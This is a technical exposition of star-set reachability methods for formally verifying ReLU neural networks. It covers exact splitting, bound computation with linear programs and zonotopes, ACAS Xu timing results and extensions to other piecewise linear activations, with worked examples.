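An unbounded predicate can still give a bounded range. If the predicate is only −1 ≤ α1 ≤ 1 and α2 is free, the basis row (1, 0) gives the interval [−1, 1]. Kellner (2015), in *Containment Problems for Projections of Polyhedra and Spectrahedra*, notes that a bounded polyhedron always has bounded projections, but an unbounded polyhedron can have them too. Antal and colleagues extend the reachability algorithms to unbounded input sets in theory, but their implementation doesn't support them.

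Finally, one set has many descriptions. If T is an invertible matrix and s a vector, we can write α = Tα′ + s and get the same points from the center c + Vs, the basis VT and the predicate CTα′ ≤ d − Cs. Descriptions can differ by more than a change of variables. The diamond is also the star set with center (0, 0), the four basis vectors

(2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2),

and the predicate that the coefficients are nonnegative and add up to 1. This version lists the corners and takes weighted averages of them. It has four coefficients where the other has two, so comparing the stored numbers says nothing about whether the two sets are equal.

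### What remains hard or impossible

Star sets with linear constraints are convex, so a union of two of them is usually not a star set, and an exact program has to keep a list of star sets. For example, the L-shaped output set from the first section consists of two segments that meet at the origin, so it needs two star sets. The smallest convex set containing it is the full triangle with corners (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and almost all of that triangle lies outside the output set.

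Set difference fails for the same reason, since cutting a small square out of the middle of the diamond leaves a frame with a hole. If the square's inequalities are known, four overlapping star sets can cover the frame, one for each side of the square. Even removing a halfspace is slightly inexact. Taking z1 + z2 ≤ 1 away from the diamond leaves the strip where z1 + z2 > 1, but a predicate made of ≤ conditions can only describe the strip with the edge z1 + z2 = 1 included.

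The difficulty of testing containment depends on the outer set. Testing whether a star set lies inside a safe region in halfspace form takes one linear program per inequality, as above, and Kellner confirms that this can be done in polynomial time. If the outer set is itself a general star set, he proves that the problem is co-NP-complete. When containment fails, a point in the inner set but not in the outer set is a short proof of the failure, but no algorithm decides every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

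The reason is the corner description of the diamond. Any polytope with known corners is a star set of that kind, and Freund and Orlin proved in 1985 that deciding whether a polytope in halfspace form lies inside one given by its corners is co-NP-complete. The problem stays hard when the inner set is a cube, a known result restated in *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (2026). Testing whether two star sets are equal is no easier, because A lies inside B exactly when their convex hull equals B, and that hull is easy to write down.

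Ordinary safety checks therefore avoid the hard case, which arises when a program tests whether one star set already covers another so that it can drop the covered one.

Sadraddini and Tedrake offer a linear program that can prove containment but can't refute it. Write the inner set as c₁ + V₁α with C₁α ≤ d₁, and the outer set as c₂ + V₂β with C₂β ≤ d₂. The program looks for a single affine rule β = Γα + s that turns the coefficients of each inner point into valid outer coefficients for the same point. The rule reproduces every point if V₂Γ = V₁ and c₂ + V₂s = c₁. It respects the outer predicate if some matrix Λ with no negative entries satisfies

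ΛC₁ = C₂Γ and Λd₁ ≤ d₂ − C₂s.

All these conditions are linear in Γ, s and Λ. The test is exact when the columns of V₂ are linearly independent. Otherwise it may fail to detect a containment.

The two descriptions of the diamond show how the test can fail even when containment holds. Suppose the box description is the inner set and the corner description is the outer one. The input (1, 1) gives the corner (2, 0), whose only outer coefficients are (1, 0, 0, 0), and the input (−1, −1) gives (−2, 0), whose only outer coefficients are (0, 1, 0, 0). An affine rule must therefore send the midpoint of these inputs, (0, 0), to (½, ½, 0, 0). But (0, 0) is also the midpoint of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which give the other two corners, so the rule must also send it to (0, 0, ½, ½). No rule can do both, so the test fails. With the two descriptions swapped, the test succeeds because the two columns of the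 box description's V are independent. In their experiments on zonotopes, Sadraddini and Tedrake found that the test was only slightly conservative.

The volume of a star set is also hard to compute. If V is square and invertible, the volume is the predicate's volume times the absolute value of V's determinant, which for the diamond is 4 × 2 = 8. The hard part is computing the predicate's volume. Kaibel and Pfetsch's *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* lists the volume of a polytope in halfspace form as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. A randomised algorithm can estimate it to within any chosen percentage, with probability at least 3/4 per run, in time polynomial in the size of the input and the inverse of the allowed error. If V has more columns than rows, many coefficient vectors give the same point and the determinant formula doesn't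 apply.

The last difficulty is listing the facets, the flat sides of the star set itself. Here too an invertible V makes it easy, because α = V⁻¹(x − c) turns the predicate into inequalities on x. For the diamond this gives back z1 + z2 ≤ 2 and its three companions. (Sadraddini and Tedrake print the same formula for any V that has a left inverse. If V has more rows than columns, one must also add equations that keep x − c in the span of the basis vectors.)

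In general the list of inequalities can be exponentially long. The cross-polytope, the n-dimensional counterpart of the diamond, has 2n corners and 2ⁿ facets. In 20 dimensions its corner description needs 40 coefficients and 42 inequalities, while the halfspace form needs 1,048,576 inequalities. *Extension Complexity, MSO Logic, and Treewidth* (2015) states the general fact that a polytope with N corners is the projection of a polytope with at most N facets. A set with many corners can also have a short description. The permutahedron, the smallest convex set that contains every ordering of the numbers 1 to n, has n! corners and 2ⁿ − 2 facets, but *Tight Lower Bounds on the Sizes of Symmetric Extensions of Permutahedra* (2009) gives it as a projection of a polytope whose number of facets grows only as n².

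Some polytopes have no such short description. *Extension Complexity of Independent Set Polytopes* (2016) cites a counting argument by Rothvoß showing that, for most polytopes whose corners have only 0s and 1s as coordinates, the number of predicate inequalities in any star set representing the polytope must grow exponentially with the dimension.

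## Computing a ReLU layer exactly by splitting neuron by neuron

The exact algorithm for ReLU networks, which Tran and colleagues published in 2019, needs only two of the star set operations, the affine map and the cut with a linear inequality. For each layer, it takes the list of star sets from the previous layer (at the first layer, just the input set) and returns a new list of star sets whose union is exactly the layer's reachable set.

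### The rule for one neuron

After the layer's affine map, the value of neuron i is cᵢ + Vᵢα, where Vᵢ is row i of the basis matrix V. Two linear programs give its minimum l and maximum u over the star set. The algorithm's next step depends on the signs of l and u.

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on everywhere. The ReLU changes nothing, so the star set stays as it is.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron outputs 0 everywhere, so the program sets cᵢ and the whole row Vᵢ to zero.
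- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable and the program makes two copies of the star set. The on copy gets one more inequality, −Vᵢα ≤ cᵢ, which means that the neuron's value is at least 0. The off copy gets Vᵢα ≤ −cᵢ, which means that the value is at most 0, and then its cᵢ and Vᵢ become zero.

In the off copy, the program has to record the inequality before it zeroes the row. If it zeroed the row first, the inequality would become 0 ≤ 0, and the off copy would keep coefficients for which the neuron is on.

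Tran and colleagues write the zeroing step as multiplication by a matrix M, the identity matrix with a 0 in place of its i-th diagonal entry. The off copy then has center Mc and basis matrix MV. A program can instead set the i-th row of c and V to zero directly.

### From one neuron to the whole network

For each layer, the program does the following:

1. It applies the layer's affine map to every star set in the incoming list.
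2. For each mapped star set, it finds the range of every neuron and notes the neurons whose lower bound is negative.
3. It goes through those neurons one at a time and applies the rule above to every piece of the star set that exists so far. One unstable neuron can therefore double the number of pieces.
4. It collects the pieces from all the incoming star sets and passes them to the next layer as one list.

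A ReLU layer can be computed one neuron at a time because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Replacing z1 with max(0, z1) doesn't change z2, so the order of the neurons doesn't affect the final union.

The formula from Liu and colleagues in the first section handles a whole layer at once, with one list of inequalities for each activation pattern. A layer with 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵ patterns, too many to try one by one. Splitting neuron by neuron produces the same pieces without listing all the patterns. If 45 of the 50 neurons are stable on a star set, the layer turns that star set into at most 2⁵ = 32 pieces.

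In the 2019 version, the program computes the ranges once for each mapped star set, before splitting it. A split at one neuron can make another neuron stable on one of the pieces, but the program doesn't update the ranges to reflect this. For example, if a single input x lies in [−1, 1] and two neurons have the values x and x − 0.5, both neurons are unstable, so the program makes four star sets. One of them is empty because it requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. An empty star set adds no points to the union, so the result is still correct, but the program would keep splitting the empty set at every later unstable neuron in the layer.

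Link (2025), in *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR*, instead recomputes the neuron's range on each piece just before deciding whether to split that piece. On the piece with x ≤ 0, the value x − 0.5 ranges over [−1.5, −0.5], so the second neuron is off there and only three star sets result. This requires two more linear programs for every piece at every neuron. Both versions compute the same reachable set and differ only in the amount of computation. *NNV* (2020), which presents the verification tool of that name, describes the tool's algorithm as an enhanced form of the 2019 one that solves fewer linear programs.

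### Why the result is exact

Write Θ for a star set just before the program handles neuron i, Θ⁺ for the part where the neuron's value is at least 0, and Θ⁻ for the part where it is at most 0. Every point of Θ lies in at least one of the two parts. On Θ⁺ the ReLU of neuron i leaves each point alone, and on Θ⁻ it does the same as multiplying by M. So

ReLUᵢ(Θ) = Θ⁺ ∪ MΘ⁻.

Because this is an equation, the step neither loses nor adds points. The image of a union is the union of the images, so we can apply the equation to every star set in the list, one neuron at a time through the layer. The affine maps between layers are also exact, so by induction over the layers, the union of the final star sets is the reachable set of the network.

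Soundness and completeness follow directly. If no star set in the final list overlaps the unsafe region, the network is safe on the whole input set. If one does, every point in the overlap is the output of some real input, so the network is unsafe. The algorithm always finishes because the network has finitely many neurons and each can at most double the list. These guarantees assume exact arithmetic.

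The two parts Θ⁺ and Θ⁻ share the points where the neuron's value is exactly 0. Tran and colleagues define Θ⁻ with a strict inequality, xᵢ < 0, in their text but with x1 ≤ 0 in their worked figure. A program has to store the ≤ form, because a predicate Cα ≤ d cannot express strict inequalities. This overlap is harmless, because the neuron outputs 0 there either way. Link likewise calls the choice of side arbitrary.

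Shared boundaries can produce extra star sets, though. For example, the L-shape from the first section comes from the segment of points (t, −t) with t in [−1, 1]. If the program computes the ranges only once, it returns four star sets: the two arms of the L and two copies of the origin. The copies come from the patterns "both on" and "both off", which each allow only t = 0. An emptiness test doesn't remove them because they aren't empty. Recomputing the ranges on each piece avoids them. For t ≥ 0, the second neuron ranges over [−1, 0], so the rule treats it as off and doesn't split.

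None of the steps adds a column to V or a new predicate variable. An affine map changes c and V, zeroing changes one row of each, and a split adds one inequality. The vector α at the output therefore still holds the coefficients that picked a point of the input set. If the input star set has center c₀ and basis matrix V₀, and an output star set has center c and basis matrix V, then the network maps the input c₀ + V₀α to the output c + Vα for every α that satisfies the output star set's predicate. Combining that predicate with c₀ and V₀ gives the piece of the input set that produced the output star set. If the inequalities of the unsafe region, written in terms of α, are first added to each output predicate, the same construction gives all the unsafe inputs as a union of star sets.

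### The small network with its matrices

In the running example, the ReLUs act on the diamond, whose predicate is the box of the input square. The neuron values are z1 = α1 + α2 and z2 = α1 − α2. Both range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable.

The program splits at z1 first. The on copy gets the inequality −α1 − α2 ≤ 0 and keeps its basis matrix. It is the right half of the diamond, a triangle with corners (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The off copy gets the inequality α1 + α2 ≤ 0, and its basis matrix now has rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). This flattens the left half of the diamond onto the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2).

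In both copies, z2 still ranges over [−2, 2], so the program splits each copy again. All four resulting star sets have center (0, 0).

| Star set | Rows of V | Inequalities added to the box | Corners of the predicate | Set of (r1, r2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (both on) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | −α1 − α2 ≤ 0, −α1 + α2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) |
| B (only z1 on) | (1, 1), (0, 0) | −α1 − α2 ≤ 0, α1 − α2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) |
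| C (only z2 on) | (0, 0), (1, −1) | α1 + α2 ≤ 0, −α1 + α2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) |
| D (both off) | (0, 0), (0, 0) | α1 + α2 ≤ 0, α1 − α2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | the point (0, 0) |

Written out in full, the predicate of B has the matrix C with rows

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, −1), (1, −1)

and the vector d = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). Three of the six inequalities are redundant, since the predicate is a triangle. The same is true of A, C and D. Because the input set has center (0, 0) and the identity as its basis matrix, the corners of each predicate are also the corners of the piece of the input square that the star set came from. So D, which is a single point in the plane of (r1, r2), still records the triangle of inputs that switch both neurons off.

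The output layer computes y = r1 + r2 by adding the two rows of V. Four linear programs then find the largest y on each star set, which determines whether the safety property holds.

| Star set | y | Largest y | Reached at α | Inequalities that prove the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2α1 | 2 | (1, 0) | twice α1 ≤ 1 |
| B | α1 + α2 | 2 | (1, 1) | α1 ≤ 1 plus α2 ≤ 1 |
| C | α1 − α2 | 2 | (1, −1) | α1 ≤ 1 plus −α2 ≤ 1 |
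| D | 0 | 0 | any | none needed |

The largest y is therefore 2, as in the first section, and the property y ≤ 2.5 holds.

A program can also check each star set by adding y ≥ 2.5 to its predicate and testing whether any α satisfies all the constraints. On A this requires α1 ≥ 1.25, which contradicts α1 ≤ 1, and the other three sets have no solution for similar reasons. This test can raise a false alarm at the limit itself. If the property were y ≤ 2, the test would look for points with y ≥ 2 and find (1, 0), which doesn't violate the property. Comparing the largest y with the limit avoids this problem.

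Suppose a deeper network passes the four star sets to a next layer that has a ReLU neuron with the value z3 = 1.5 − r1 − r2. On A, B and C, z3 ranges over [−0.5, 1.5], so the program splits each set. On D, z3 is always 1.5, so D stays whole. The result is seven star sets, one fewer than the eight that three neurons could produce. On A, the new neuron has center 1.5 and basis row (−2, 0), so the copy of A where the neuron is on gets the constraint 2α1 ≤ 1.5, and the copy where it is off gets −2α1 ≤ −1.5.

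Link works out a similar example with nonzero biases. The input is the same square, and the two neurons' values are 2x1 + x2 + 1 and x1 + 3x2 − 1. When the first neuron is on, the split adds −2α1 − α2 ≤ 1, with the bias on the right-hand side. Both neurons are unstable, and there are again four star sets: a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (4, 3) and (0, 1), its two edges along the axes, and the origin. Link checks the property −r1 + 2r2 ≤ 3 by testing whether each set overlaps the unsafe region. None does, and the largest value of −r1 + 2r2 is 2.

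### How many star sets there can be

Each of a network's N neurons can at most double the number of star sets, so there are at most 2ᴺ output star sets. Each neuron also adds at most one inequality to a star set. If the input set has p inequalities and m predicate variables, each output star set has at most p + N inequalities and exactly m variables.

Tran and colleagues use these numbers to bound the whole safety check. In the worst case, the check tests 2ᴺ systems of inequalities, each with N + p + s inequalities in m variables, where s is the number of inequalities in the safety specification. The small network, with N = 2, p = 4, s = 1 and m = 2, reaches this limit, so its check consists of four systems of seven inequalities in two variables.

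Solving one system per star set is enough when the unsafe region is the set of points that satisfy all s inequalities. Tran and colleagues instead define the safe region this way, so the unsafe region contains every point that violates at least one inequality and is usually not convex. A program then needs to solve up to s linear programs per star set, one for each inequality. The number of star sets is the same in both cases and is normally the larger problem.

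For a real network, the worst case can be absurdly large. Tran and colleagues tested their algorithm on the ACAS Xu networks, a set of 45 networks that give collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft. Each has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which makes 300 ReLUs and a limit of 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ star sets. For the network N2_8 and the input set of property φ3, the algorithm produced 421. (φ3 requires that, for a certain box of inputs, the output "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score of the five. The lowest score decides the advice.)

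A split replaces one star set with two, so getting from one star set to 421 takes at least 420 splits. Nine neurons could produce 2⁹ = 512 star sets if each of them split every star set. The count is lower here because of the network's weights and the size of the input box, and a later section covers when such reductions disappear.

The star sets also take little storage. With 50 neurons in a layer, five variables and at most 310 inequalities (ten for the input box and one for each ReLU), a star set takes at most (50 + 310) × (5 + 1) = 2,160 numbers. All 421 star sets need at most about 910,000 numbers, or roughly 7 megabytes in double precision.

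Star sets computed for one property can be reused to check other properties with the same input set. Tran and colleagues changed φ3 into a condition on two output scores that the network violates, and found that 60 of the 421 star sets reach the new unsafe region. They didn't have to recompute the reachable set, which on average took about 95% of the verification time in their experiments, with the safety check taking the rest.

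Different star sets never interact, so processor cores can work on them at the same time. In the 2019 experiments, run on a 96-core cloud machine, verifying φ3 on N2_8 took 790.07 seconds on one core and 80.45 seconds on ten, a speed-up of 9.8 times. With 90 cores it took 31.04 seconds, only 2.6 times as fast as with ten. This is probably due in part to the structure of the algorithm. The program divides each layer's incoming star sets among the cores, but the first layer has only one, so a single core does all of its work. Each later layer ends only when the star set that takes longest is finished.

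### Other piecewise linear activations

The proof of exactness uses only the fact that the ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so the same method works for other activation functions with a finite number of straight pieces. The program cuts the star set at the points where the pieces meet. On each part, it multiplies the neuron's row and center by the piece's slope and adds the piece's constant to the center. Antal and colleagues wrote out the details for four such functions in 2023.

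| Activation | Definition | What happens to neuron i on each part |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | x if x ≥ 0, otherwise γx with a fixed γ between 0 and 1 | unchanged where x ≥ 0; multiply cᵢ and Vᵢ by γ where x ≤ 0 |
| HardTanh | x, but never below a or above b | unchanged between a and b; below, Vᵢ = 0 and cᵢ = a; above, Vᵢ = 0 and cᵢ = b |
| Hard sigmoid | 0 below a, 1 above b, a straight ramp between | on the ramp, subtract a from cᵢ and then divide cᵢ and Vᵢ by b − a; elsewhere Vᵢ = 0 and cᵢ = 0 or 1 |
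| Unit step | one constant below a threshold, another from the threshold up | Vᵢ = 0 on both parts and cᵢ is the constant |

(Some of the published formulas contain misprints. Antal and colleagues print the lower constant of the unit step in the vector that should hold the upper one. Link's table of cases swaps the two constants for star sets that need no split, and it gives 0 instead of 1 for the top of the hard sigmoid.)

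Leaky ReLU differs least from ReLU. The predicates in the small network stay the same, but the rows that ReLU sets to zero are multiplied by γ instead. With γ = 0.1, star set D has basis rows (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1). It is a small triangle with corners (0, 0), (−0.2, 0) and (0, −0.2), whereas with ReLU it was a point. The largest y is still 2, but the smallest is now −0.2. Since γ isn't zero, the scaling is invertible and no dimension is lost.

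With HardTanh, a star set can split into three, and the middle part gets two new inequalities, one for each end of the range. Link's *Star Set Based Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, following Masara (2023), gives a worst case of 3ᴺ star sets with up to 2N added inequalities each.

Suppose the small network used HardTanh with the limits −1 and 1 instead of ReLU. Both neurons range over [−2, 2], so each neuron has three cases, which makes nine star sets if the program finds the ranges only once. Where neither neuron hits a limit, the output is the square with corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). The other eight star sets are the edges and corners of this square, so it already contains them. Finding the ranges again on each piece reduces the nine star sets to five, because z2 stays within [−1, 1] wherever z1 is at least 1 or at most −1. One star set would be enough, but in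 both versions the program would need one of the containment tests from the previous section to detect this.

The argument that lets both halves of a ReLU split include the boundary fails for the unit step, because the unit step jumps there. Suppose the step outputs 0 below the threshold 0 and 1 otherwise, and a layer has two neurons that both receive the input x, with x in [−1, 1]. The two outputs are always equal, so the true reachable set consists of (0, 0) and (1, 1). Now split at the first neuron and include x = 0 in both halves. In the half with x ≤ 0, the first output is set to 0. The second neuron's input ranges over [−1, 0], which includes the threshold, so the program splits again and finds that x = 0 gives a second output of 1. The result contains (0, 1), which the network never produces. Link's table of cases has this problem because it uses inclusive halves for the unit step.

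Including the boundary in both halves can only add points, so the method remains sound for the unit step but is no longer complete. Antal and colleagues avoid the error by defining the lower part with a strict inequality, x < 0. Ordinary linear programs don't allow strict inequalities, but adding a variable t gives the same effect. The program maximizes t subject to x ≤ −t, and the method keeps the part only if the maximum is greater than 0. The solver Z3 accepts strict inequalities directly.

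*Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) extends the method to every piecewise linear activation function. A function with k pieces can split a star set into up to k parts at each neuron, so N neurons can produce up to kᴺ star sets. The exact method also works unchanged on unbounded input sets, because neither the cuts nor the changes to c and V need finite ranges, and the 2025 implementation supports such sets. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent have no linear pieces to split by, and the paper describes the exact reachability problem for them as undecidable in most cases.

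## Finding the range of each neuron

Before applying the ReLU to a neuron, the exact algorithm needs the signs of the neuron's lower and upper bounds, which determine whether the star set splits. If these signs were known in advance, a ReLU layer would require little more than copying some matrices, setting some rows to zero and adding some inequalities.

### Where the time goes

Finding the signs takes much longer than computing the affine maps. In the ACAS Xu networks, an affine map between two layers of 50 neurons takes 50 × 50 × 6 = 15,000 multiplications per star set, which a processor finishes in microseconds. Finding the exact ranges of the 50 neurons takes 100 linear programs in five variables for each star set, and near the end of the network each program can have about 300 inequalities. For property φ3 on network N2_8, up to 421 star sets enter the last ReLU layer, so that layer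 alone could require 42,100 linear programs.

Measurements agree with this estimate. Bak (2020), in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, first found that his program spent most of its time making unnecessary copies of sets. The next bottleneck was the linear programs that bound the neurons. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, timed each type of layer in VGG19, a large image classifier. The affine layers (convolutional and fully connected) took little time. The ReLU layers and the max-pooling layers (which keep only the largest value in each small patch of an image) took most of the time because both need ranges.

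The same paper estimates that finding exact ranges at one layer for one set of images with 224 × 224 pixels and 32 channels would take "about 10 hours" if each linear program takes 0.01 seconds. Each image has 1,605,632 pixel values, counting each channel separately. Solving one linear program per value would take 4.5 hours, and solving the two that a range requires would take 8.9 hours, so the estimate is right if it counts both bounds and rounds up.

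### From predicate ranges to linear programs

A much cheaper bound uses only the ranges of the predicate variables. Suppose that each αⱼ lies between aⱼ and bⱼ. Then Vᵢⱼαⱼ lies between the smaller and the larger of Vᵢⱼaⱼ and Vᵢⱼbⱼ, whatever the other variables do. Adding up the smaller values gives a lower bound for neuron i, and adding up the larger ones gives an upper bound:

cᵢ + Σⱼ min(Vᵢⱼaⱼ, Vᵢⱼbⱼ) and cᵢ + Σⱼ max(Vᵢⱼaⱼ, Vᵢⱼbⱼ).

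This takes two multiplications per entry of V. For the large set of images above, with 25 predicate variables, that is about 80 million multiplications, which take less than a second. Tran and colleagues therefore estimate all the ranges this way first. This rules out a split for most pixels, and they solve linear programs only for the rest.

The formula uses only the box formed by the separate ranges of the predicate variables, and ignores every inequality that links two or more of them. The points c + Vα with α anywhere in that box form a zonotope that contains the star set, called an outer zonotope. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that a program doesn't have to store this zonotope separately. An affine map changes the center and basis vectors of both sets in the same way, and so does setting a neuron's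 row to zero. The program therefore keeps one c and one V for both, plus the numbers aⱼ and bⱼ. In the exact algorithm, interval arithmetic on the predicate variables and an outer zonotope with the same box give identical bounds. The bounds can differ when a program relaxes neurons instead of splitting, because the star set and the zonotope then enclose the ReLU in different shapes.

Two linear programs per neuron give the exact range, since they take every inequality into account.

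In the small network, star set B contains the values for which z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0. In B, r1 = α1 + α2 and r2 = 0, and the predicate defines the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Two neurons in the next layer are z3 = 2.5 − r1 − r2, from the first section, and z4 = r1 + 0.5, which is new.

| Method | Range of z3 | Range of z4 |
|---|---|---|
| Input box, α1 and α2 in [−1, 1] | [0.5, 4.5] | [−1.5, 2.5] |
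| Tightest box, α1 in [−1, 1] and α2 in [0, 1] | [0.5, 3.5] | [−0.5, 2.5] |
| Two linear programs | [0.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 2.5] |

The input box is enough to decide whether z3 is on. Its upper bound is 2 too high, but its lower bound is positive, so the neuron is on and a linear program would give the same decision. For z4, both boxes allow negative values. Only the linear program uses the inequality α1 + α2 ≥ 0, which the split at z1 added, and it finds that z4 is at least 0.5.

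The interval arithmetic from the first section would also have worked here. It starts from the range of r1, which is never negative because r1 is the output of a ReLU, and gives [0.5, 2.5] for z4. But the predicate ranges give tighter bounds for z1 + z2 on the whole diamond, so a program can compute the bounds both ways and keep the tighter one at each end.

### What a loose range does to the result

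Suppose the program relies on the input box and splits B at z4. The on copy gets the inequality −α1 − α2 ≤ 0.5, which every point of B already satisfies, so it is B with a redundant inequality. The off copy gets α1 + α2 ≤ −0.5, which contradicts α1 + α2 ≥ 0, so it is empty. Their union is still exact. The same is true for any unnecessary split, because the equation ReLUᵢ(Θ) = Θ⁺ ∪ MΘ⁻ from the previous section holds whether or not the neuron is unstable.

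A loose range therefore slows the program but doesn't change the reachable set. The program does have to discard the empty copies, or at least never treat their quickly computed bounds as bounds on real outputs. The off copy of B contains no points, but it still has a center, two basis vectors and a box for α, so the formula for predicate ranges gives r1 the range [−2, 2] there. A program that compared such ranges with the unsafe region could report a violation that no input causes. Solving one linear program shows that the copy is empty. Solving one before the split instead would show that z4 is never negative, which would also avoid the copying.

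An error in the other direction is dangerous. If a computed range is too narrow, the program may treat an unstable neuron as stable and lose real outputs, and it could then declare an unsafe network safe. The interval formula can't produce too narrow a range except through rounding. A linear program solved in floating-point arithmetic can also be slightly wrong, and Bak and colleagues did not correct for this, mainly because they knew of no solver that was both fast and careful to round outwards. (When a program replaces splits with a triangle relaxation, loose ranges also make the result larger, as the next section explains.)

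### How many linear programs a program can avoid

Bak and colleagues added several shortcuts to the exact algorithm one after another and timed each version. They tested properties φ1 to φ4 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, 180 cases in total, on a laptop with a limit of ten minutes per case.

The baseline splits the star set in two at every neuron and uses linear programs to test whether each half is empty. The next version instead computes the neuron's minimum and maximum values. It was faster, even though only the signs of these values are needed, because it avoids the copies and extra inequalities that the emptiness tests require.

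The first shortcut reduces two linear programs to one. The program keeps one known point of the star set and transforms it along with the set. On B, the point might be α = (0, 1), where z4 is 1.5. This proves that z4 can be positive, so the program only has to minimise z4. The minimum is 0.5, so the neuron is on. For a neuron with the value 1.5 − r1 − r2, the same point gives 0.5 and the minimum is −0.5, so one linear program is enough to prove that the neuron is unstable. The minimum occurs at α = (1, 1), which becomes the known point of the off copy. The program needs both linear programs only when the known point gives exactly 0.

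The second shortcut checks the outer zonotope first. If its range lies on one side of zero, the neuron needs no linear program. If the range includes both signs, the neuron still needs at least one, because the zonotope contains points outside the star set. The zonotope can prove only that branching is impossible, although Bak's slides describe it as proving that branching is possible. If it rules out branching for 45 of the 50 neurons in a layer, the number of linear programs for a star set falls from 100 to ten, or to five with the help of a known point.

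The third shortcut is to bound all the neurons of a layer right after the affine map, then recompute after each split only the ranges that still included both positive and negative values. A neuron that is on throughout a star set is also on throughout every piece of it. If such a neuron comes after five unstable ones, a program that waits until it reaches the neuron might bound it on 32 pieces instead of once. However, the shortcut may compute an unstable neuron's range several times.

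The last shortcut shrinks the box of predicate ranges after each split. Without it, the zonotope keeps the whole input box no matter how many times the star set has been cut. Bak and colleagues tried two methods. One solves two linear programs per predicate variable to find the tightest box. The other uses only the newest inequality and needs no solver. It starts at the corner of the box where the inequality holds with the most slack and moves along each edge until the inequality becomes an equation. If this happens before the edge ends, the method moves the side of the box to that point. For example, the inequality 2α1 ≤ 1.5 lowers the upper limit of α1 from 1 to 0.75.

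On B, this simple method gives no improvement. The split at z1 added α1 + α2 ≥ 0 and the split at z2 added α1 ≤ α2. The boundary of each inequality is a diagonal of the square, so the half that satisfies it still spans [−1, 1] in both directions. The linear programs find the bound α2 ≥ 0, which follows only from the two inequalities together.

The table gives the times for two of the cases and the number of cases each version finished, counted from the paper's full list of measurements. From the third shortcut on, each version includes the zonotope, the known point and the early bounds.

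| Version | φ3 on N1_1 (seconds) | φ2 on N1_1 (seconds) | Cases finished, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test both halves for emptiness | 526 | over 600 | 124 |
| Two linear programs | 232 | 404 | 131 |
| Known point | 116 | 159 | 147 |
| Zonotope, then two linear programs | 125 | 368 | 131 |
| Zonotope, then known point | 80 | 165 | 147 |
| Early bounds for the whole layer | 58 | 128 | 152 |
| Box tightened by linear programs | 103 | 67 | 157 |
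| Box tightened by the simple method | 58 | 46 | 166 |

The zonotope helps much less on the hard cases than on the easy ones. Adding it to the known point cut the time for φ3 by about a third, but φ2 took slightly longer and the number of finished cases stayed at 147. On the hard cases, a zonotope built on the full input box is so loose that its ranges nearly always include zero. Tightening the box fixed this and cut the time for φ2 from 128 seconds to 46.

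Tightening with linear programs nearly doubled the time for φ3. With five inputs, it requires ten extra linear programs for every new piece, and the better ranges did not save enough time to make up for them. A 784-pixel image would require 1,568. The simple method also takes time but never calls the solver. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted their choices to the ACAS Xu networks, and the best combination may be different for networks with many more inputs.

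### The 2021 study and later filters

Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Piecewise Deep Neural Networks*, added the zonotope filter to the algorithms in NNV. Each star set carries an outer zonotope, which gives a quick estimate of a neuron's bounds and shows whether a split can occur there. They report that the filter significantly reduced the number of linear programs and the computation time, and that their method ran 20 to 1,400 times as fast as Reluplex, an older verifier that adapts the simplex method for linear programs to handle ReLUs.

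That comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because Reluplex is a different algorithm. Link notes that star sets were already faster than Reluplex even without a filter, and in 2019 Tran and colleagues had reported a speed-up of 19 times on several processor cores. The one-at-a-time measurements by Bak and colleagues are better evidence of what the filter contributes.

Bak's tool, nnenum, later gained another quick way to bound each neuron's value. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that, besides zonotopes, nnenum can now use one linear function that lies below the value and one that lies above it, as the methods DeepPoly and CROWN do. The same update lets users replace GLPK, the free solver nnenum uses for its linear programs, with the commercial solver Gurobi, which Bak and colleagues had described in 2020 as probably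 faster. Restricted kinds of star set called hexatopes and octatopes make the linear programs easier to solve.

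## Replacing splits with a triangle relaxation

Knowing a neuron's range also makes it possible to avoid splitting. Along with the exact algorithm, Tran and colleagues published an over-approximate one that returns a single star set for each layer. It handles neurons that are on or off across the whole star set the same way the exact algorithm does. For an unstable neuron, it encloses the two pieces of the ReLU's graph in a triangle.

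### The triangle and its three rows

Suppose the neuron's value x ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u. Over this range the graph of the ReLU runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with those three corners. If β stands for the neuron's output, the sides of the triangle are

β ≥ 0, β ≥ x and β ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality keeps the output on or below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). This line is furthest from the ReLU at x = 0, where it allows an output as high as −lu/(u − l) although the real output is 0. For a range of [−2, 2], that error is 1.

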